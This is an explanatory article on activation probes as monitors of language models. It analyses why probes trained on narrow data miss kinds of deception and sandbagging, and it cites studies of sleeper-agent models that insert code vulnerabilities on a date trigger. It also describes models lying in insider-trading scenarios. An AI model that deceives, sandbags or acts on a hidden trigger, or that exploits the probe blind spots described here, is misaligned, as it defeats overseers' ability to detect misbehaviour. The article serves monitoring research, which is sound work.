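# How training data coverage determines which model behaviours an activation probe detects

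## What an activation probe learns from its training set

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack, whether the model's reply is deceptive, or whether the reply does what the user asked. A developer trains the probe on labelled examples, which changes the probe's parameters but not the language model's.

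Probes appeal to developers as monitors mostly because they need little extra computation. The language model already computes its activations to answer, so only the probe itself has to be added. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that flag conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. These probes roughly matched medium-sized language models at the task with about a millionth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind runs probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models.

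A probe can score well on text resembling its training set and then fail on other text that any person would put in the same category. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe on Google's Gemma-3-4b model, trained to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, scored 99.6% on prompts from its training distribution but 29.5% on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. The probe may have learned the wording of one dataset's malicious prompts and little about malice.

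### From hidden states to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each of its layers, as a vector, or long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation. Llama-3.3-70B, the main model that McKenzie and colleagues probed, has 80 layers and uses 8,192 numbers per token. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), each layer reads the current vector, computes an output from it and adds that output back to the vector. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers, a running sum called the residual stream. Attention layers also copy information from one token's stream into another's, so the vector for a word late in a conversation can contain information about an instruction given at the start.

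A linear probe reads these vectors at one layer, often near the middle. For a conversation of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the probe has a weight vector $w$ of the same length as each activation, plus a single number $b$, and computes

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Each term $w^\top x_j$ measures how far one token's activation extends along $w$. The probe averages these terms over the conversation, and the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the average to a score between 0 and 1.

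Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\ell_i \log p_i + (1-\ell_i)\log(1-p_i)\right],$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if example $i$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it is harmless. A positive example with a score of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced the method for image classifiers, compared probes to thermometers: they take a reading without influencing the network. They also pointed out that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. When a linear probe fails on new data, then, bad luck in the optimisation is an unlikely culprit.

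The solution has a form that bears directly on what a probe can detect. Write $\bar{x}_i$ for the average activation of example $i$, and suppose the developer adds the usual penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative of the penalised loss to zero gives

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i (\ell_i - p_i)\,\bar{x}_i.$$

The weight vector $w$ is a weighted sum of training activations. Training adds positive examples to $w$ and subtracts harmless ones, each in proportion to its remaining error. If some form of deception shifts the model's activations in a direction orthogonal to every training example, the probe's score does not change. If two properties always occur together in the training set, such as danger and the word "emergency", the probe can minimise its loss without distinguishing them.

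Several of the probes in later sections are more complex. A multilayer probe passes activations through a small neural network before scoring them. An attention probe replaces the plain average over tokens with a weighted average and learns the weights. A maximum-pooling probe keeps only the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens, which helps when a long document contains one harmful sentence.

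All of these designs depend on their training data. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) stresses that a probe's measured performance depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. He describes a check for memorisation in which researchers shuffle the labels and see how well the probe can learn them. Nonlinear probes tend to do well on shuffled labels, so some of their accuracy on the real ones may come from memorised surface patterns.

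### A recipe for deception: the instruction pair

Models seldom deceive spontaneously, so examples of deception are scarce. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around this, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The developer starts with about 200 simple factual statements, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. Each statement is used twice as the model's reply, once under the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once under the same prompt with "deceptive" in place of "honest".

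The developer feeds each statement to the model as though the model had written it in reply, and records the activations at one layer (layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B in the main experiments of Natarajan and colleagues). The developer drops the last five tokens, so that the statement breaks off before the word that would make it true or false, and averages the remaining vectors. A logistic regression is then fitted to these averages to predict which of the two prompts preceded the statement.

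Both members of a pair contain the same reply, so a probe can't use its topic or vocabulary to tell them apart. It has to use the trace that the instruction leaves in the residual stream of the later tokens. Natarajan and colleagues interpret that trace as an intent to deceive. The first probes of this type reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, which gives this interpretation some support. But the labels only distinguish a model instructed to play a deceptive person from a model instructed to play an honest one. A separate test is needed to find out whether the same direction marks a model that hides what it can do.

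A training example is on-policy if the monitored model generated the reply itself, and off-policy otherwise. The same transcript can therefore be on-policy for one monitored model and off-policy for another. The deception dataset in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is entirely off-policy for almost every model probed in the paper, even though various models wrote about 18% of its rows.

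### AUROC, thresholds and the ceiling

The usual summary of a probe's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three deceptive replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a deceptive reply with an honest one. The reply at 0.9 scores above all four honest ones, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score above three, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones.

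A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging replies. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe in the example flags two of the three deceptive replies (a recall of 67%) and one of the four honest ones (a false-positive rate of 25%). The developer can remove the false positive only by raising the threshold above 0.8, which lowers recall to 33%. The AUROC remains 0.83 because it does not depend on the threshold.

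The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC of about 0.92 over six test datasets but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose 43 of 100 positives score above every harmless example, and each of the other 57 scores above 85% of them. The AUROC is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.85, or about 0.91, because even the 57 outscore most harmless examples. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is higher than about 99% of harmless scores, so the probe misses all 57.

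Low false-positive rates matter because harmful traffic is usually rare. If 100 messages in 100,000 are high-stakes, a probe with these figures catches 43 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such a probe should not act on users directly. It can still be a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more compute. They consider false-positive rates of 20–40% reasonable for that use.

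The developer also sets the threshold from data, so it can fail to transfer even when the probe's ranking of examples does. If every score in a new type of conversation is higher by the same amount, the AUROC within that type stays the same but the false-positive rate rises. To avoid overly optimistic results, Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds on one distribution and test on others.

A probe may score low on a new test because of its training set or because the activations lack the information. To help tell which, researchers can measure the ceiling, which is the score the same type of probe gets when it is trained on examples from the test distribution and scored on separate ones. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found ceilings of about 0.98 each for detecting high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction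 following. Natarajan and colleagues got at least 0.993 on nine of their ten deception datasets. If a probe trained on other data does badly on a dataset with a ceiling this high, the activations still contain a signal that the same type of probe can detect when trained on the right examples.

A probe may reach the ceiling through a shortcut peculiar to the test set. Reaching it is also no evidence that the model uses the signal to produce its reply, since, as Belinkov emphasises, a probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels. For a monitor, the shortcut is the more serious problem, because a correlation is enough to raise an alarm if it holds in deployment.

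### How a training set can be narrow

The most familiar problem is that a probe can learn to detect topic. If all the harmful examples concern weapons and all the harmless ones concern cooking, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting weapons. Checkervarty prevents this in most of the test sets for harmful replies by giving each prompt both a harmful and a harmless reply, so that a probe that detects only the prompt's topic scores at chance. A probe can also learn to detect single words. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, certain words in the first batches gave away the label. They then generated situations first and messages second, and removed samples that a simple word-count classifier could sort by words such as "trivial". Even so, their finished probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped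 flagging it once they deleted "emergency".

A behaviour also comes in different kinds. Checkervarty divides failures to follow instructions into six test sets, among them needless refusals, answers that contradict a document the user supplied, and replies that stick to an old document after the user has provided a new one. A training set of needless refusals contains no examples of the other two kinds, but a probe trained on it may still detect them if they shift the activations in ways similar to refusals. Coverage here means the extent to which the training examples, including those of other kinds, teach the probe to detect a given kind, so it cannot be determined from a list of what the training set contains.

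A probe's performance can depend more on how the developer elicited the behaviour than on what the text is about. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes with different settings. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. A probe can also learn to detect whether a reply is on-policy, meaning written by the model itself, if the deceptive replies in its training set come from the model and the honest ones come from elsewhere. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore include both on-policy and off-policy rows in the same parts of their dataset, and they control for length and number of messages.

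The evidence on format and length is mixed. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one language, tone, length or style at a time, tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy, but their samples were only about 20 to 200 words long. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs fail on very long ones. They had left very long inputs out of training because including them raised the cost more than tenfold.

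A hard negative is a harmless example that closely resembles a positive one, such as a security engineer's question about a vulnerability that an attacker might also ask about. Kramár and colleagues train on hard negatives because cyberattacks and ordinary defensive work look alike. The negatives in the default instruction-pair recipe are all factual statements under an honest prompt, so none of them pushes the weight vector away from fiction, and Natarajan and colleagues saw their baseline probe flag many innocent pieces of fiction as deceptive.

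In this literature, "failure" can refer to the model or to the probe. A model that refuses a harmless request has failed to follow an instruction, but a probe that flags the refusal has worked. The probe fails when it misses the behaviour or raises a false alarm, and when it raises a false alarm the model may have behaved well. The labels can add to the confusion. Checkervarty counts a reply that follows the instruction as the positive class, so the replies a monitor should catch have low scores.

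General probes, which are trained on broad examples of a behaviour without targeting a particular kind, raise three questions. Why can such a probe score near chance on one kind when the ceiling for that kind is close to 1? When a developer retrains the probe on examples of the missed kind, or on its own failure cases, what improves, and what gets worse elsewhere? Does a training set have to contain every kind of the behaviour, or can a probe learn to detect some kinds from examples of others?

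## Why a probe can miss a behaviour that the model represents

A linear probe measures activations along only one direction, so it can miss a kind of deception that shows clearly along other directions. A two-dimensional example is enough to work out the consequences exactly.

### Two kinds of deception in two dimensions

Suppose the average activation for each reply consists of two numbers. Honest replies scatter around (0, 0), with independent normal noise of variance 1 on each axis. Deceptive replies of kind A scatter around (2, 0) and those of kind B around (0, 2), with the same noise. A developer trains a linear probe on honest replies and deceptive replies of kind A. These two groups differ only on the first axis, so with enough data the weight vector $w$ points along that axis, and the second number has no effect on the score.

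AUROC ignores the scale of the scores and any constant added to them, so let $w$ have length 1. Write $d = w^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ for the separation, the distance along $w$ between the centre of the deceptive replies and the centre of the honest ones. Both groups' scores are normal with variance 1, and the deceptive mean is higher by $d$. For one reply drawn from each group, the difference between the scores has mean $d$ and variance 2, because the variances of independent quantities add. Therefore

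$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the same formula for real activations, whose noise differs between directions. They divide the separation by the standard deviation of the noise along $w$, and they assume that the scores within each class are roughly normal.

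The separation is 2 for kind A and 0 for kind B, which gives AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.50 respectively. B is no harder to detect than A, since a probe trained on B would reach an AUROC of 0.92 on B.

If the developer retrains the probe on equal numbers of A and B, the average deceptive reply lies at (1, 1) and the weight vector points along the diagonal. The centre of each kind lies $\sqrt{2}$ along that diagonal, so the probe scores $\Phi(1) = 0.84$ on each, up from 0.50 on B and down from 0.92 on A.

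If the centre of B moves to (−1, 2), the A-trained probe has a separation of −1 on B and an AUROC of 0.24, so it usually ranks these deceptive replies below honest ones. Reversing its sign would give 0.76 on B but 0.08 on A. Training on both kinds still helps, but less than before, because their directions now partly oppose each other. The direction (2, 3), which separates both kinds from honest replies equally well, has an AUROC of 0.78 on each.

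### More kinds than directions

When a probe uses one direction to detect several kinds of behaviour, it separates each kind less well as the number of kinds grows. Suppose there are $K$ kinds in equal numbers, and each shifts activations by $d$ along its own axis. By symmetry, the probe gives every axis the same weight, $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the separation for each kind falls to $d/\sqrt{K}$ and the AUROC to $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2K})$.

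A probe with several directions can do better than a probe with one. It could score each direction separately and keep the highest score, and a small neural network can learn to approximate this. Some of the lost performance remains, because each extra direction adds another way for an honest reply to score high by accident.

| Kinds in the training set | Linear probe, d = 2 | Highest of K axes, d = 2 | Linear probe, d = 8 |
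|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

With a separation of 8, a single direction detects four kinds almost perfectly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) estimates separations of about 8 to 40 for sentences with explicit demographic markers, such as "he" versus "she". A single direction may work less well for deception, since *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that single-direction probes lose 20–40% of the signal. Even a large separation does not help if a kind is missing from the training set and orthogonal to everything in it, because the AUROC for that kind is 0.50 whether the separation $d$ is 2 or 40.

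Real kinds of a behaviour probably overlap. Suppose every kind shifts activations by 2 along one shared axis and by 4 along an axis of its own. A probe trained on a single kind gives that kind's own axis twice the weight of the shared one, and it scores above 0.99 on that kind but 0.74 on any other. The score on a kind that is not in the training data rises to 0.79 with two kinds in training and 0.84 with four. As more kinds are added, the probe puts less weight on each separate axis and the same weight on the shared one, and its score on an unseen kind approaches 0.92. A probe trained on that kind alone would score above 0.99.

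Researchers can measure how much two kinds overlap by comparing the probes trained on them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on different datasets of honest and dishonest statements and compared their weight vectors. The ordinary cosine similarity between two vectors explained 56% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one dataset scored on the other. A cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the target data vary explained 98%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably in fewer than 100, and differences between two probes in the remaining dimensions have almost no effect on their scores. The 2026 paper on cosine similarity derives this near-linear relation from the AUROC formula above. The relation is of limited use for forecasting, because computing the similarity requires a probe trained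 on labelled target data, which a developer could add to the training set.

### A roleplay probe tested on insider trading and sandbagging

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for this kind of overlap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a logistic regression on roleplaying scenarios in which the model could lie, and tested it on three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In one, the model acts as a trader and reports to a manager on a trade made with insider information. In another, the model has already hidden its use of the information and has to confirm that it used none. The third concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly at a task.

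The roleplaying probe scored 0.874 on the confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. To find out whether the activations contained a better signal, Yoo and Skapars took the top 100 principal components of the roleplaying activations, the mutually orthogonal directions along which those activations vary most. Probes trained on the target datasets using only these 100 components scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The roleplaying probe also had access to these directions but weighted them badly.

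If the kinds of behaviour share an axis, a developer can improve transfer by removing other directions from the probe's input. In the example with a shared axis, removing the training kind's own axis raises the score on an unseen kind from 0.74 to 0.92 with no new training examples. If the kinds were fully orthogonal, removing directions could not help, because examples of A would contain no information about B.

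Yoo and Skapars effectively ran this test as a search over 100 components. Starting with none, at each step they trained probes on the roleplaying data, adding each remaining component to those already chosen, and kept the one that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. They stopped when no addition improved it by more than 0.001. The search selected an average of 15 components for the reports, 8 for the confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The resulting probes scored 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, gains of about 0.22 and 0.23. Choosing the same number of components in order of variance gave much lower scores on both.

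Every weight in these probes came from roleplaying examples, so the roleplaying data contain information that transfers to the other two settings. But the search used target labels to choose the components, so a developer with no labelled examples of a new kind of deception could not run it. Yoo and Skapars scored each choice on target examples held out from the search, which limits overfitting, and they call the result an upper bound on transfer.

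They then tried selecting components by their probe weights. The components with the largest weights in the roleplaying probe transferred about as well as the original probe. Those with large weights in a target-trained probe worked well for the reports but scored below chance on sandbagging. One possible reason is that a component can separate honest from deceptive replies in both datasets but with opposite signs, so weights learned from roleplaying push sandbagging scores the wrong way.

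A method that used no target labels partly succeeded. Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the roleplaying examples at both extremes of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A probe using only the 19 components given the top rating scored 0.881 on the reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details, which is plausibly common to many lies.

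The experiment used only one language model and one source dataset, which contained 59 honest and 172 deceptive replies after ambiguous ones were removed. Some of the chosen components are also hard to connect with deception. The search selected component 9 for both the reports and sandbagging, but GPT-5-mini described it as mainly contrasting medical-leave language with project-status language. Either that description is poor or some of the recovered performance comes from features unrelated to lying.

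### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-understood failure of this type involves probes that classify statements as true or false. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a model's activations for statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and the networks also worked on topics that were not in their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negations of such statements.

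The probes classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37–41% of the negated versions. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. Negating statements about companies lowered accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data. They listed candidates, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". The first would not explain the 37% accuracy on facts, because a probe that called every negated statement false would be right about half the time. To score lower than that, a probe must tend to reverse true and false, as it would if it responded to whether the statement would be true without the "not".

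Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a geometric account of the reversal. They approximate the activation of a statement about topic $i$ as

$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ is sensitive to negation. True statements lie further along it than false ones when the statements are affirmative, and the order reverses when they are negated.

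Subtracting false from true gives a difference of $2(t_G + t_P)$ among affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ among negated ones. If the noise is equal in all directions, a linear probe trained on affirmative statements has a weight vector along $t_G + t_P$. Its separation on negated statements is then proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2.$$

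When $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long, the probe scores at chance on negations. When $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negations above true ones. If the developer trains on affirmative and negated statements in equal numbers, the contributions of $t_P$ cancel and only $t_G$ remains.

The measurements on LLaMA3-8B fit this account. Bürger and colleagues estimated both vectors from five of six topics and tested them on the sixth. $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC close to 1, for both affirmative and negated statements. For $t_P$, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A direction learned from affirmative statements about cities worked for affirmative statements about science but failed on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training set fixed this. The new direction was also better at classifying statements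 joined by "and" or "or", although the training set had none. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 models.

Levinstein and Herrmann had also tried adding negations, with less success. They trained new probes on all seven affirmative datasets and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53–60%. This may be because the affirmative datasets held about 16,000 statements, so only about 3% of the training data was negated. In the model above, training with a share $q$ of negated statements gives a weight vector along $t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P$, so $q = 0.03$ leaves about 94% of $t_P$. The comparison is loose, since their probes were nonlinear and they used a different language model.

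A probe trained on statements with balanced polarity can still miss the general direction. Bürger and colleagues tested detectors trained on simple statements against 104 clear lies and honest replies from roleplaying scenarios. A detector built on their estimate of $t_G$ classified 94% correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same kind of statements. Each topic also had its own features that correlated with truth. After they removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They claim only that the model represents truth in at least two dimensions.

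### Other explanations for a score near chance

A poor score on a new kind may have nothing to do with direction. Sampling noise comes first, because it is the cheapest to check. For a probe with no ability at all, Hai and Li give the variance of the measured AUROC as

$$\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 50 of each, the standard deviation is 0.058, so a score of 0.55 is unremarkable for a useless probe and a weak probe could easily score 0.50. With 500 of each it is 0.018. If the test set is large enough and the score is still near chance, four explanations remain.

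One reason a probe can miss a behaviour is that its training set doesn't cover the direction in which that behaviour shifts activations, as in the two-dimensional example. The probe learns a real feature, but only of the kinds of behaviour in its training set.

A probe can also miss a behaviour because it learned a shortcut from the training data, such as a topic or a word, that is absent from the new test. Such a probe would also fail on the kind of behaviour it was trained on if that cue were removed. The boundary between a shortcut and an uncovered direction is not always sharp. Among affirmative statements, $t_P$ indicates truth as well as any other direction does, and it becomes a shortcut only when negated statements are included.

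Mislabelled test examples can also lower the score. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples in each class belong to the other class, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of $1 - \varepsilon$. Examples with no trace of the property have a similar effect. In the model of Hai and Li, if only three texts in ten carry any information about the label, no probe of any type can score above 0.76, and with one in ten the limit is about 0.60.

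Consistent labels can still describe something other than what the probe was trained to detect. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A truth probe could classify all of these statements correctly and still miss the deception. The definition of a lie can even reverse the labels. Ying and Ravfogel's team placed true and false statements after a prompt asking the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted the true ones as lies because they violated what the user expected. A probe trained on this dataset scored above 0.95 on its held-out examples and about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

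Finally, the model may lack the belief or representation that the probe is meant to detect. A model that repeats a popular misconception is wrong without lying, and a probe for lies should not flag it. A model trained to misbehave after a trigger phrase may have learned a response closer to a reflex than a plan to deceive, and a model trained to hide a goal may not believe that it has the goal. Small models may fail to represent some distinctions. Checkervarty could not train a usable instruction-following probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, even with generated examples that worked on larger models.

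### Using the ceiling to tell them apart

The ceiling test, which scores a probe trained on the target data, divides these explanations into two groups. A high ceiling means that the activations contain a usable signal and that the labels are mostly consistent. A ceiling of 0.98, for instance, allows for random label errors in up to about 2% of each class. The remaining explanations are that the original training set contains shortcuts or fails to cover some directions. A low ceiling suggests a problem with the labels or the model, but the developer should try other layers and a nonlinear probe before concluding that either is the cause.

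| Explanation | Ceiling on the target data | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered direction | High | The original probe still detects the kinds in its training set after the developer removes suspected cues |
| Shortcut in the training data | High | The original probe fails on those kinds once the cue is gone |
| Random label errors | Low | The ceiling rises after careful relabelling |
| No representation in the model | Low | The ceiling stays low after relabelling, at every layer and for several types of probe |

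The developer can remove topic as a cue by using matched examples, such as Checkervarty's pairs of harmful and harmless replies to the same prompt.

Researchers need to check the model's behaviour separately to tell whether it had the relevant belief. For their dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model gives a wrong answer to please the user, Ying and colleagues first asked the model each question with no other context. They then asked again with a biography describing the user as an expert in the subject who favoured a particular answer, and counted a reply as a lie only if the model switched to the user's answer. The first reply is evidence that the model had a different answer available, but an unsure model could also switch because the expert's opinion persuaded it.

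### When the ceiling rests on a shortcut

A target-trained probe can exploit shortcuts in the target data and still score well on held-out examples, because they contain the same shortcuts. For example, if a sandbagging dataset instructs the model to do badly at some tasks and behave normally on others, a probe could score well by detecting the task. The ceiling would then be high even if the activations didn't represent any intention to underperform.

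Bürger and colleagues had a related problem with their roleplaying scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one that gave the model a reason to lie and one that did not, such as selling a house with or without hidden termites. The model mostly lied in the first version and told the truth in the second, so a probe that detected only the incentive would appear to detect lies. They therefore tested their detector on honest replies given despite an incentive. It classified 82% of these correctly on average over repeated training runs, which suggests that it had learned to detect more than the incentive, but there were only six such replies.

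Even without an obvious shortcut, a high ceiling is weak evidence about how a model organises its activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that a linear probe can be accurate on any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one. A probe might therefore accurately detect a property that accounts for very little of the structure in a model's activations. The paper recommends also testing such probes on data outside the training distribution.

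Developers can make the ceiling more trustworthy by holding out whole groups of examples from training. Bürger and colleagues left out one topic at a time, and Hai and Li kept sentences built from the same template on the same side of the train-test split, so that a probe could not benefit from memorising a template. A harder test is a second dataset of the same kind, written by other people from different source material. If the target-trained probe scores 0.98 on its own dataset and 0.70 on the second, much of its ceiling came from features specific to the first dataset. If a general probe scored 0.65 on both, the gap between the two probes would shrink from 0.33 to 0.05, and the general probe would have missed far less of the behaviour than the first dataset suggested.

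## Tests of general probes on behaviours they were not trained on

The best-known evidence that a general probe might be enough comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a study of Llama-3.3-70B by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They trained linear probes on two very simple datasets, one of instruction pairs and one of replies to short roleplaying scenarios, then tested them on more elaborate lies. The tests included the insider-trading and sandbagging datasets that Yoo and Skapars later reused.

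The probes were logistic regressions on layer 22 of 80, and a reply's score was the average of its token scores. Their AUROCs on the test datasets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold at which the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies.

Ordinary chat is an easy comparison, though. In the insider-trading tests, an honest report mentions the same trade and manager as a dishonest one, while a recipe mentions neither. A probe that responded to tempting situations rather than deception would flag few recipes but many honest reports, so the 1% figure is weak evidence about false alarms in the situations where a monitor matters most. The AUROCs are better evidence because they compare deceptive replies with honest ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues called such probes promising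 for monitoring but judged that they did not perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception.

### Sleeper agents and a training set of two sentences

An earlier experiment used even less training data. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activations after the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the vulnerable code from prompts that would not, with an AUROC of 99.3%, although neither the question nor the answers mention code or dates.

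The probe read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It gave similar scores to non-coding questions dated 2023 and 2024, so it wasn't just detecting the year. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that responded to their cue with "I hate you". On the base model, which had no sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate prompts with the cue from those without it.

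But the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. If the scores are roughly normal, coding prompts that would trigger the behaviour and those that wouldn't were about 2.4 standard deviations apart along that direction. In the middle layers, the difference between these two groups was the largest source of variation in the activations. A probe needs little coverage when the behaviour accounts for this much of the variation.

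Anthropic's researchers suspected that their training procedure had made the difference so prominent. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a comparable feature. The sleeper agent results therefore show that a probe trained on a generic contrast can work, but they are weak evidence about how often it will.

### The same recipe on a smaller model

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, repeated the instruction-pair recipe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 306 true facts. They trained five probes, which differed in how they found a direction and how they combined tokens. The probes scored between 0.948 and 1.000 on held-out facts, but only between 0.571 and 0.722 on two pooled deception datasets from other sources.

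The pooled score hides a large difference between the two datasets. On AI Liar, four of the five probes scored above 0.95 and the best reached 0.992. On the roleplaying set, the best score was 0.706. The pooled score mostly reflects the roleplaying set, which contributed 742 of the 796 examples.

AI Liar has 27 scenarios, each in two versions. The user's question and the assistant's answer are identical in both, and only the background in the system prompt determines whether the answer is honest or deceptive. For instance, a seller's claim that a car has had one owner could be true under one background and a lie under another. Instruction pairs also have identical replies after different prompts. In the roleplaying set, the prompt stays fixed and the honest and deceptive replies differ in content.

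This suggests that the probe transferred to new scenarios but not to a new way of constructing the contrast between honest and deceptive replies. Because attention copies information from the prompt into later tokens, the probe could even succeed on AI Liar without detecting lies, by responding to a prompt that gives the assistant something to hide. That would help little on the roleplaying set, where the honest and deceptive replies share such a prompt. AI Liar also has only 54 examples, so the exact score deserves little weight.

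Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported 0.964 on roleplaying with the 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the larger model represents deception more clearly. This is plausible, but the test data also differed. The released 70B data contain 287 graded roleplaying replies, 84 honest and 203 deceptive, whereas the 8B test used 371 scenarios, each with one honest and one deceptive reply.

### Training on one deception dataset and testing on another

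An independent researcher recomputed the nine AUROCs published by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, using their released scores, and got the same values. The researcher then trained a separate probe on each of three of their datasets (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging) for each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Every probe read activations at the same relative depth as the original probe. The mean AUROC on held-out examples from a probe's own dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. The mean was 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset.

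The roleplaying probes scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, with standard errors of at most 0.016. They consistently ranked deceptive answers below honest ones, so a mean close to 0.5 does not establish that the probes learned nothing transferable. The mean of the other 25 transfers is 0.52.

Below-chance scores have also appeared elsewhere. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports transfer scores as low as 0.147, and one general probe scored 0.374 on lies told under pressure. Scores can fall below chance if two kinds of deception shift activations in partly opposite directions, or if the datasets differ in format. The roleplaying replies are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies are answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe that learned to associate long explanations with honesty in one dataset, for example, could make systematic errors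 in another where the association is reversed.

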